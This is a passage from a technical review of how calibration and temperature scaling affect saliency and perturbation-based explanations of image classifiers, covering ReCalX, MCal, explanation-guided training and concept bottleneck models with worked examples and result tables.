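$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{p_c}{T}\sum_j p_j\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

With two classes, the gradient of the class probability $p_c$ is $p_c(1-p_c)/T$ times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. That factor is the same for every pixel, so changing the temperature scales the whole map equally, and the usual rescaling of the colours hides the difference. With more classes, a higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely ones, so the pattern itself can change.

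Some popular methods avoid this dependence. Grad-CAM highlights regions by weighting the feature maps of a late layer with the gradients of a class score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) says this score is normally the logit, though *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that some software uses the probability instead. When the score is the logit, temperature scaling divides the whole map by one number, and rescaling the map removes this effect. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradients of the probability as the image fades in from a blank reference. Temperature changes how much each step contributes to the average, so it can alter the map even with two classes.

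### Saliency from altered images

Perturbation-based explanations alter parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one region at a time. RISE covers many random combinations of regions and averages the masks, weighting each by the score the network gives the masked image. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the score as far as possible. LIME switches regions on and off at random, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses the model's coefficients to measure each region's importance.

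Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are regions of the image, and the payoff $U(S)$ is the network's probability for a class when only the regions in $S$ are visible. One reveals the regions one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change that region $i$ brings:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\bigl[\,U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\,\bigr]$$

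where $S$ contains the regions revealed before $i$. The values add up to the difference between the probability for the full image and that for the blank one. With $d$ regions there are $2^d$ combinations, so practical versions such as Kernel SHAP use a sample of them.

As an example of the role of temperature, suppose a network that tells cats from dogs receives an image of a cat's face split into three regions, with the following margins of "cat" over "dog".

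| Visible regions | Margin | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Ears | 1 | 0.731 | 0.583 |
| Muzzle | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.542 |
| Eyes | 3 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Ears and muzzle | 2 | 0.881 | 0.661 |
| Ears and eyes | 4 | 0.982 | 0.791 |
| Muzzle and eyes | 6 | 0.998 | 0.881 |
| All three | 7 | 0.999 | 0.912 |

At $T = 1$, the Shapley values are 0.29 for the eyes, 0.13 for the ears and 0.08 for the muzzle. At $T = 3$, they are 0.25, 0.07 and 0.09, so the muzzle ranks above the ears. The muzzle helps most when the eyes are also visible, but at $T = 1$ the confidence is already close to 1 in that case and has little room to rise. The logits are the same at both temperatures, so the ranking depends on how confident the network is as well as on what it has learned.

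### Blanked images are shifted images

Ordinary training sets contain nothing like a photograph with half its area blacked out. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Its predictions often changed even when they removed the least important patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original one.

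The colour used to fill blanked-out regions affects LIME explanations. Jain and colleagues computed explanations with eight fill colours, and for the ResNet-50 the most important regions under two colours agreed hardly more than random selections would. A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out. Its predictions stayed far more stable when patches were left out. Retraining the ResNet on partly blanked images also reduced the problem.

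Some researchers try to reduce the shift by filling blanked regions with a less conspicuous color than black. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), for example, uses the median pixel value of the training set. Jain and colleagues measured which classes a network predicts on blanked images, but not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A network could predict "maze" too often and still be calibrated if it made those predictions with low confidence.

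### The first test

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested whether calibrating a network changes its saliency maps. They computed maps for five trained convolutional networks whose confidence did not match their accuracy, recalibrated each network on 2,500 to 3,000 labelled images, and computed the maps again.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Dirichlet calibration |
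|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Food-101 | 44.7% | 20.0% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68.1% | 20.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 14.8% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-50, Food-101 | 81.7% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Birds | 79.8% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

Scafarto and colleagues compared the maps on 2,500 further images per dataset, using a similarity index based on human perception. Calibration changed the maps of all four methods in the main experiment: plain gradients, integrated gradients, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. The maps from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, which use only the network's output on altered images, changed most. In early trials, the maps from Grad-CAM and two methods that pass a score backwards through the layers, LRP and DeepLIFT, changed so little that the researchers left these methods out of the main experiment. Grad-CAM's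 use of logits would explain why its maps changed so little. The researchers did not test LIME or Shapley values.

To test whether calibration improved the maps, Scafarto and colleagues blurred pixels in order of importance and tracked the predicted class's score. If a map marks the right pixels, the score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. Calibrated networks start from a lower confidence, so the researchers rescaled every curve to start at 1. Calibration reduced the area for Meaningful Perturbation and, to a lesser degree, for RISE, but had little effect on the two gradient methods. It also made the maps smoother. For Meaningful Perturbation, a measure of the highlighted area's raggedness fell about tenfold, and adding slight noise to the image changed the maps much less.

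The deletion result needs careful interpretation because temperature affects the score curve as well as the map. Suppose blurring some pixels lowers a two-class margin from 6 to 3. The confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 4.5%. At $T = 2$, the same change lowers it from 0.953 to 0.818, or 14%, so an identical map can get a better result after calibration. Scafarto and colleagues checked for this effect by deleting regions in random order, and found similar curves before and after calibration. That makes a large distortion unlikely, though deleting the most important pixels first may affect the margins differently from random deletion.

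They also tried a range of fixed temperatures on two CIFAR-100 networks, and the deletion area for Meaningful Perturbation was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network. The area must rise at very high temperatures regardless of the maps, because all probabilities approach $1/K$ and the rescaled curve becomes flat, so only the location of the minimum is informative.

Calibration may affect Meaningful Perturbation so much because the method balances the drop in the score against penalties on the size and raggedness of the mask. In the cat example with all regions visible, a small change in the margin changes the confidence about 30 times as much at $T = 3$ as at $T = 1$. When the network is overconfident, the score therefore barely responds to changes in the mask at first, and the penalties dominate the search. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune those penalties, so calibration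 may have partly compensated for the lack of tuning.

### How miscalibration distorts measured importance

Scafarto and colleagues calibrated their networks on intact images, but the explanations that changed most are computed from altered images. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows what calibration on altered images contributes to such explanations.

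They start from the importance of a set of regions $S$ over a whole dataset. Let $f_S$ be the network's output when only those regions are visible, and $f_\emptyset$ its output when the whole image is altered. The predictive power of $S$ is the amount by which seeing those regions lowers the average log loss:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[-\log f_\emptyset(X)_Y] - \mathbb{E}[-\log f_S(X)_Y]$$

Decker and colleagues prove that this splits into three terms:

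$$v(S) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)}_{\text{baseline bias}} + \underbrace{I(f_S(X), Y)}_{\text{mutual information}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(f_S)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The baseline bias measures how far the output for a fully blanked image is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. It is the same for every choice of visible regions, so it does not affect how those choices rank. The mutual information is how much the network's output on $S$ reveals about the true class, whether or not the probabilities are right. The calibration error measures how far those probabilities are from the actual class frequencies, and it is subtracted in full. This is the standard decomposition of the log loss, applied to partly blanked images. If the network is calibrated on every kind of altered image, including fully blanked ones, the baseline bias and calibration error are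 both zero, and predictive power equals mutual information.

Suppose a network classifies images of two equally common animals and assigns each a probability of 0.5 when shown a blank image, so the baseline bias is zero. When shown only the animal's head, it has a confidence of 0.95 but is right 80% of the time. When shown only a patch of background of the same size, it has a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time.

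| Visible part | Mutual information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.053 |
| Background | 0.082 | 0 | 0.082 |

The head gives the network more than twice as much information about the class as the background does, yet the background gets the higher importance. Overconfidence on images that show only the head lowers the head's importance by 0.140, which is more than its 0.111 advantage in mutual information.

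The theorem concerns how important features are for predicting the true label across a dataset. A saliency map for one photograph usually shows what influences the probability of the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct, so the decomposition does not apply to it directly.

### One temperature for each level of blanking

Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which fits a separate temperature for each level of alteration. If an image has $d$ regions and $|S|$ of them stay visible, the level is $(d - |S|)/d$, the share that is blanked or blurred. The procedure has four steps:

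1. Divide the levels from 0 to 1 into ten equal ranges.
2. For each range, take 200 labelled images and make ten randomly altered copies of each, with a share of altered regions in that range.
3. Fit the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these 2,000 copies, using the true labels.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the logits of each altered image by the temperature for its range.

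In the example above, the head and the background cover equal areas, so ReCalX gives them the same temperature. If both are equally common in the fitting data, that temperature is 1.89. Confidence falls to 0.83 for the head and 0.61 for the background, and their predictive power becomes 0.190 and 0.065. The head now correctly ranks above the background, although the network is now underconfident on the background. ReCalX corrects the average error at each perturbation level, but the theorem requires calibration on each set of regions separately.

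They tested the method on ImageNet with four networks, including SigLIP, a vision-language model like CLIP. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level, estimated on at least 5,000 new images. The errors are in log-loss units, not percentages.

| Network | Alteration | No correction | Temperature fitted to intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Blanked | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
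| DenseNet-121 | Blanked | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | Blanked | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | Blanked | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | Blurred | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet-121 | Blurred | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Vision transformer | Blurred | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | Blurred | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

For two-class predictions that are right 80% of the time, an error of 0.26 would correspond to a confidence of about 0.975, and an error of 0.008 to about 0.85.

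Ordinary temperature scaling worsened the vision transformer's calibration with both kinds of alteration. That would happen if the network was underconfident on intact images, because the fitted temperature would then also raise its confidence on altered images, where it was already too high. For the two convolutional networks, ordinary temperature scaling removed between 30% and 64% of the largest error. This may be why Scafarto and colleagues, who tested only convolutional networks, saw improvements without fitting anything to altered images.

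For three of the four networks, blurring instead of blanking lowered the uncorrected calibration error by more than ordinary temperature scaling did on blanked images. The error usually grew as more of the image was blanked, but for the ResNet-50 it was largest when little was blanked, so no single correction for all altered images would suit every network.

The exact values may be inaccurate because this calibration error covers the full distribution over a thousand classes, which makes it very hard to estimate from a few thousand images. The estimator Decker and colleagues used also becomes unbiased only as the sample grows without limit. The direction of the effect is better supported, since ReCalX had the lowest error for every network and alteration in the table, and also in their tests on numerical tabular data.

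### Whether the explanations improve

Lower calibration error on altered images does not by itself make an explanation better, so Decker and colleagues tested how much explanations change when the image changes very slightly. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and three explanation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and removing one feature at a time. ReCalX made explanations more stable on average for every combination of network, method and alteration.

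| Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) | LIME, blanked: before | LIME, blanked: ReCalX | Kernel SHAP, blurred: before | Kernel SHAP, blurred: ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.349 | 1.190 | 1.403 | 1.335 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.174 | 0.952 | 1.500 | 1.425 |
| Vision transformer | 1.498 | 1.155 | 1.631 | 1.571 |
| SigLIP | 1.215 | 0.963 | 1.714 | 1.659 |

The gains were 12 to 23% for LIME on blanked images but only 3 to 5% for Kernel SHAP on blurred ones. The worst-case figures also improved, though one only went from 0.777 to 0.776. Stability is a limited test because a map that marked the same pixels in every photograph would be perfectly stable.

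An earlier workshop paper by Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, compared the explanations with the regions that people consider important. For Shapley values, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for a DenseNet, from 0.126 to 0.172 for a vision transformer and from 0.196 to 0.221 for SigLIP. For LIME, no gain exceeded 0.02. The share of positive importance inside the box around the labelled object also rose, by at most 2.4 percentage points. But agreement with people does not show that a map describes the network accurately. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water, and it would score badly on both measures.

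The most direct test is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the network without them and measure how much worse it gets. Decker and colleagues ran this test only on tables of numerical data. On a dataset about electricity, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33% when the ranking came from ReCalX and by 24% when it came from the original network. Scafarto and colleagues skipped the test for images because it takes too much computation. It therefore remains open whether recalibration helps find the image regions that a network needs.

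### The bound for a single image

Decker and colleagues also offer a guarantee for explanations of single images. Let $\phi$ be the explanation and $\phi^*$ the one that a network calibrated on all altered images would give. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi - \phi^*\|^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all sets of visible regions. They conclude that better calibration on altered images is what protects the explanation.

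The bound is too loose to support that conclusion. For 95% certainty, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the added term is $\sqrt{8 \times 3.0}$, or about 4.9, even if the calibration error is zero. A Shapley value for a probability is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values differ by at most 2, and the left-hand side cannot exceed 4, so the bound holds for every possible explanation at this level of certainty.

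Realistic differences are much smaller still. If every region counts in favour of the class, the values are positive and sum to at most 1, so the left-hand side is at most $2/d$. With 50 regions, that is 0.04. The added term falls to 0.04 only if one accepts a guarantee that holds with a probability of 0.02%. Reducing the largest error from 0.262 to 0.008, as ReCalX did for the vision transformer, lowers the bound by about 0.5, from 5.4 to 4.9, but both values exceed the largest possible difference. The case for recalibrating explanations of single images therefore depends on the experiments.

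### Which network does the new explanation describe?

ReCalX changes the probabilities before it computes the explanation, so the explanation might describe a different network from the one in use. Decker and colleagues answer that, for every set of visible regions, the corrected output has the same mutual information with the true class as the original output. Dividing the logits by a known temperature loses no information, because multiplying by the same number recovers them. The division also never changes the predicted class, and Decker and colleagues argue in their workshop paper that the behaviour to be explained therefore stays the same.

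This answer holds for the network's decisions but not for the importance of each region. In the cat example, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 loses no information and leaves the prediction unchanged for all eight combinations, yet it reverses the order of importance of the ears and the muzzle. Preserving mutual information is a weak condition, since swapping the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" on every image would also satisfy it but would reverse the sign of every contribution. Requiring the predicted class to stay the same rules out the swap, but not the change in ranking.

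ReCalX also chooses the temperature by how much of the image the explanation method has blanked out. A scan that already had a wide black border counts as intact, but a similar-looking scan whose border the method blackened gets a different temperature. Because the corrected probabilities depend on the mask as well as the image, no single recalibrated classifier that sees only the image can produce them all.

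ReCalX keeps the predicted class, so if blanking changes a network's prediction from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", ReCalX lowers the confidence in "crossword puzzle" but cannot restore "flatworm". Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct this change with MCal, which replaces the logits $z$ of a blanked image with $Wz + b$. They fit the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the prediction on a blanked image matches the network's prediction on the intact one, preferably with a separate fit for each level of blanking.

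When parts of chest X-rays were blacked out, a vision transformer's mix of predicted classes differed from its mix on intact images by 0.170 without correction, 0.165 with temperature scaling and 0.009 with MCal. Temperature scaling had almost no effect because it cannot change which class scores highest. Filling the gaps with the average pixel value instead of black gave inconsistent results across datasets. On brain scans, MCal also led LIME and Shapley explanations to pick out regions that better preserved the original prediction on their own.

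The two methods fit their corrections to different targets. ReCalX uses the true labels, so its explanations show how much information each region gives the network about the correct label. MCal uses the network's own predictions, so its explanations show how well each region supports the network's decision, even when that decision is wrong. Neither correction explains why a system in use reported a confidence of 0.99. That explanation must use the probabilities the system actually produces, with whatever temperature it applies to ordinary images.

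## Does training a network on explanations change its calibration?

Computing an explanation after training leaves the network unchanged, but training a network on explanations changes its weights, so it can change the confidence on every image. Only a few studies of image classifiers trained this way measured ECE. Several report lower values, but none shows that the explanations caused the improvement. Higher accuracy or plain regularisation (any constraint that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely) could also have lowered ECE.

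### Penalising attention outside a marked region

In the first main design, people mark the parts of each image that should not matter, and the loss penalises the network for responding to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set $A_d = 1$ for each irrelevant pixel $x_d$ and $A_d = 0$ for the rest. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

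$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \sum_d \Bigl(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\Bigr)^2$$

One experiment used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for digits without squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares overcame the problem.

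The penalty can also lower confidence directly. With two classes, a confidence $p$ and a margin $\Delta$ between the logits, it becomes

$$\lambda\,(2p-1)^2 \sum_d A_d \Bigl(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x_d}\Bigr)^2$$

The network can reduce the penalty by making the margin less sensitive to the marked pixels, as intended, or by shrinking all its logits. Halving the logits lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81 and cuts the penalty to about an eighth, but the network still relies on the background as much as before, relative to the object. The penalty can therefore act like a temperature above 1, but one that isn't fitted to data.

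Other versions lack this shortcut. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, compute a Grad-CAM map for each chest X-ray that shows a disease and keep the most salient half. With $H$ as the kept area and $M$ as the area inside the radiologists' boxes, they add

$$L_{\text{exp}} = 1 - \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|}$$

to the classification loss, multiplied by a coefficient. They rescale each map first, so multiplying all logits by the same positive number does not change this term. It can affect confidence only indirectly, by changing what the network learns.

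If training on explanations changes which features a network uses, the effect on calibration could matter most under distribution shift. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of training photographs. A network that uses only the background is right 95% of the time and can be calibrated at a confidence of 0.95. In a new region where the background matches only 60% of the time, its confidence is 35 percentage points too high. A network that uses the animal's shape, and is right 85% of the time in both places, stays calibrated at 0.85. Both networks are calibrated on the original photographs, so the benefit shows up only in a test on shifted images.

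It is doubtful that the penalties reduce reliance on the background. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured patch that usually matched the label. Penalties on the saliency map increased the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cues became random. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They did not measure calibration, but if a penalty mostly changes the map, it is unlikely to improve calibration much under shift.

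### Training on the network's own saliency maps

The second main design needs no marked regions. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, compute the gradient for each pixel during training, replace the pixels with the smallest gradients by random values, and run the network again on the altered image $\tilde{x}$. The loss is

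$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\bigr)$$

The second term is zero when the network gives both images the same probabilities. Training with this term makes the output less sensitive to unimportant pixels, which might stop noise from producing confident errors.

This training does not necessarily lower confidence, however. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the full image and 0.70 on the altered one. The second term of the loss is then 0.20 with $\lambda = 1$, the value Ismail and colleagues used. Lowering the first probability to 0.70 would reduce this term to zero but add 0.31 to the classification loss, whereas raising the second to 0.95 would reduce it to zero without increasing the classification loss. Minimising the loss therefore favours more confidence on altered images, even if the random values have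 destroyed useful information.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, also train on images masked with saliency maps, but they use a separate method, focal loss, to improve calibration. They aimed to make rankings of explanation methods more consistent from image to image.

### ExCon and the meaning of "shift"

*ExCon* (Zhang, Jang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early attempt to measure calibration. It builds on supervised contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give images of the same class similar feature vectors and images of different classes dissimilar ones. A simple classifier then turns the vectors into class probabilities. The encoder is normally trained on two randomly cropped or recoloured versions of each image. ExCon replaces one with a version that keeps only the pixels with a Grad-CAM score of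 at least 0.5, provided the network still classifies that version correctly. A variant, ExConB, also uses the misclassified versions, as examples of background that the encoder is trained to separate from the real classes.

Grad-CAM needs a classifier, so the method alternates between training the encoder and training the classifier. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, both variants had a lower ECE than ordinary contrastive learning with the same alternating schedule. But ordinary two-stage contrastive learning, which finishes training the encoder before the classifier, had the lowest ECE of all. With the Adam optimiser, the ECE of all the alternately trained networks became very small.

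The paper's summary describes this as better calibration under distributional shift. The shift here is the change in the encoder's feature vectors while the classifier is learning from them. ECE was not measured on corrupted photographs or images from a new source, so the results cannot show whether ExCon helps when the images in use differ from the training images.

### A lower ECE on MRI scans

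*SaRF* (You, Wiest and Reyes, 2023) tested a network on a real difference between training and use. The network identifies which of six types of MRI sequence produced a brain scan. Public scans usually have the skull removed to protect patients' privacy, so the network was trained on scans without skulls and tested on 600 complete ones.

The method adds two terms based on the network's own saliency to the loss, without masking anything. One makes the saliency for different classes as distinct as possible. The other makes the network's features resemble the saliency for the true class and differ from that for the other classes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ECE over five training runs.

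| Training loss | ECE |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.5% ± 1.7 |
| With both saliency terms | 5.8% ± 1.1 |
| With the distinctness term only | 5.0% ± 1.0 |
| With the feature term only | 4.5% ± 1.4 |

The paper's summary reports that calibration error fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, but in the detailed results the 4.5% is for the feature term alone. The full method, which gave the best classification, reached only 5.8%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. All the runs were also tested on the same 600 scans, far fewer than were needed to detect a miscalibration of 2% reliably in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues.

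Accuracy changed far more than ECE. You and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 93.5% for the baseline and 97.6% for the full method, but these figures come from scoring each sequence type as a separate yes-or-no question. Measured across all six classes at once, accuracy rose from about 80% to about 93%. If ECE was computed on the same predictions, average confidence was between 74% and 87% for the baseline and between 87% and 99% for the full method, so it almost certainly rose. The network became much more accurate and its confidence rose by roughly the same amount, so the saliency terms did not work by making it more cautious. This is a useful result, but the comparison does not include temperature scaling, which might have lowered the baseline's ECE more than the full method did.

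### Better maps are not evidence of better calibration

Faruqui and Dubey's chest X-ray study is much larger, with 224 networks covering seven diseases, eight losses and four strengths of the explanation term. It measured accuracy and localisation but not calibration. As the explanation term grew stronger, more of the total saliency fell inside the radiologists' boxes. Median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly and accuracy varied more between networks. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images, with clearly better localisation and mixed effects on classification.

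These results don't show whether confidence rose, fell or stayed the same. The X-ray networks' probabilities may also be unreliable in a clinic, because Faruqui and Dubey trained on equal numbers of images with and without each disease. Label shift would make the networks overestimate the risk wherever the disease is rarer than in the training images.

A saliency map that changes less under noise is not a better sign of calibration. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to increase its loss as much as possible. The resulting maps were sparser and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but output-side stability got worse on all three datasets. This measure compares changes in the map with changes in the logits, so a worse score means that the map changes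 more for a given change in the logits, not that the outputs became unstable.

A gradient map shows the slope of a logit, not its value, so the map can change a lot while the logit barely changes. For example, adding a ripple of $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a logit changes it by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 1. Bhusal and colleagues found that blurring the network's internal feature maps during training further improved the stability scores, but they did not measure calibration. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.9% to 80.5%, so a previously calibrated network would stay calibrated only if its confidence fell by about as much.

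### Do random regions work as well?

The main challenge to explanation-guided training comes from research on networks that answer questions about images. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that make a network more sensitive to regions people consider relevant. They repeated the training with irrelevant regions as targets, then with random regions. The table shows test accuracy.

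| Target regions | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the targets were not statistically significant. A penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero reached 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by regularisation. The common answers in this benchmark differ between training and test, so it helps a network to rely less on which answers were common in training. On a benchmark without that difference, the same training lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

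This benchmark rewards forgetting to an unusual degree. Later work found that the right regions can matter. *VisFIS* (2022) combines four explanation-based loss terms, and its gains disappeared when the regions were random. The main cause was the term that trains the network on the marked region alone, which makes sense because a random region may not contain the answer. The term that penalises sensitivity outside the region did no harm with random targets.

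That second result fits the original gradient penalty. If every pixel is marked as irrelevant, the loss of Ross and colleagues becomes a general penalty on gradients, which researchers had used since 1992 to improve performance on new data. *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup* suggests that random targets work for this reason, by making the network respond more smoothly. The same could apply to calibration, since the penalty favors smaller logits whichever pixels are marked. Morosini and colleagues' loss, which lowered ECE without using explanations, also encourages smoother predictions.

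Other results favour informative targets, but on measures other than calibration. *GazeAct* (2026) trained robots to attend to where human operators looked, and compared this with uniform targets, central targets and targets from a saliency model. Real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), better guide maps raised accuracy on one out-of-distribution set of photographs from 46.6% to 56.8%.

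The closest evidence on calibration comes from methods that blend training images. Besides Mixup, these include CutMix, which pastes a random patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels in the same proportion. Saliency-guided mixing tries to keep the important parts of both visible. *Co-Mixup* (2021) reports these ECE values:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
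| No mixing | 3.9% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Input mixup (plain blending) | 17.7% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| CutMix (random patches) | 5.6% | 12.0% | 4.3% |
| Puzzle Mix (saliency-guided) | 7.5% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Co-Mixup (saliency-guided) | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Co-Mixup gave the best calibration on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where Puzzle Mix did worse than no mixing, but plain blending did best on ImageNet. The methods also differ in ways other than their use of saliency. Mixing tended to make networks underconfident, which a temperature below 1 can reduce.

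When guidance does help, it may do so by correcting the labels. If CutMix pastes a patch of empty grass from a dog photograph over 30% of a cat photograph, the label becomes 30% dog although no dog is visible. *OA-CutMix* (2026) accounts for the objects' positions when setting the label, and it lowered the average ECE of a vision transformer from 8.75% to 3.27%. The method works by making the labels more accurate and does not require the network's attention to change.

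### A control that could settle it

To separate the explanation from regularisation, researchers could train otherwise identical networks with four losses.

| Added to cross-entropy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline |
| Gradient penalty on all pixels | General smoothing |
| Gradient penalty outside another image's marked region | Regions of realistic size and shape in the wrong place |
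| Gradient penalty outside the image's own marked region | The correct region |

The penalty strength would need to be tuned separately for each target, because a random target might otherwise perform worse only because its penalty was too strong or too weak. Each network would also need its own fitted temperature, so that a general drop in confidence is not mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. The comparison should include several training runs and at least 10,000 test images, covering both familiar and naturally shifted images, and should report the Brier score as well as ECE.

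If the correct regions give better calibration than regions borrowed from other images, it matters which parts of the image are marked. If the two do equally well, people need not mark regions to improve calibration. The test should also include reversed regions, which mark the object as irrelevant, because in datasets where the object is usually in the centre, a borrowed region would still cover much of it.

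## How does a concept-based classifier arrive at its confidence?

Some concept-based classifiers first estimate which human-readable attributes, called concepts, an image shows, and then compute the label's probability from those estimates alone. A network trained on explanations, by contrast, still computes its confidence directly from the image. Other concept methods only examine an already trained network and leave its confidence unchanged.

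### Probing a finished network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to test whether a network's output depends on a given concept. To find out whether its "zebra" score depends on stripes, one runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For a photograph $x$ with activations $h(x)$, the sensitivity to stripes is the slope of the zebra logit in that direction:

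$$S(x) = \nabla z_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If stripes raise the logit in 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. Random pictures can also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5.

A TCAV score of 0.8 is neither the probability that a photograph shows a zebra nor the probability that it shows stripes. Temperature scaling does not change the score, because the score uses only the sign of a logit's slope. *α-TCAV* (2026) calls the method's yes-or-no count "overconfident", meaning the explanation score rather than the classifier's confidence.

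In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict concepts from a network's activations. When a person supplies the correct concepts for an image, the method searches for activations that are close to the original ones but match those concepts, and passes them through the rest of the network. This changes the network's confidence for that image but not for any others.

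### From image to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, uses concepts for every prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept predictor computes a logit $\ell_j$ for each concept, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell_j}}$$

Unlike softmax, the sigmoid treats each concept separately, so "yellow wing" and "pointed beak" can both be near 1. The label head then receives only the concept values. It is often a weighted sum for each class, followed by softmax. A person who notices a wrongly detected concept can replace its value, and the head recomputes the label. This is called an intervention.

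Koh and colleagues tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts. Their CBMs misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. The CBMs got about 3% of the concepts wrong on average, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the standard network, so training on concepts made them easier to predict from the network. Koh and colleagues also graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, but those models output a number instead of class probabilities, so they have no confidence in the sense used here.

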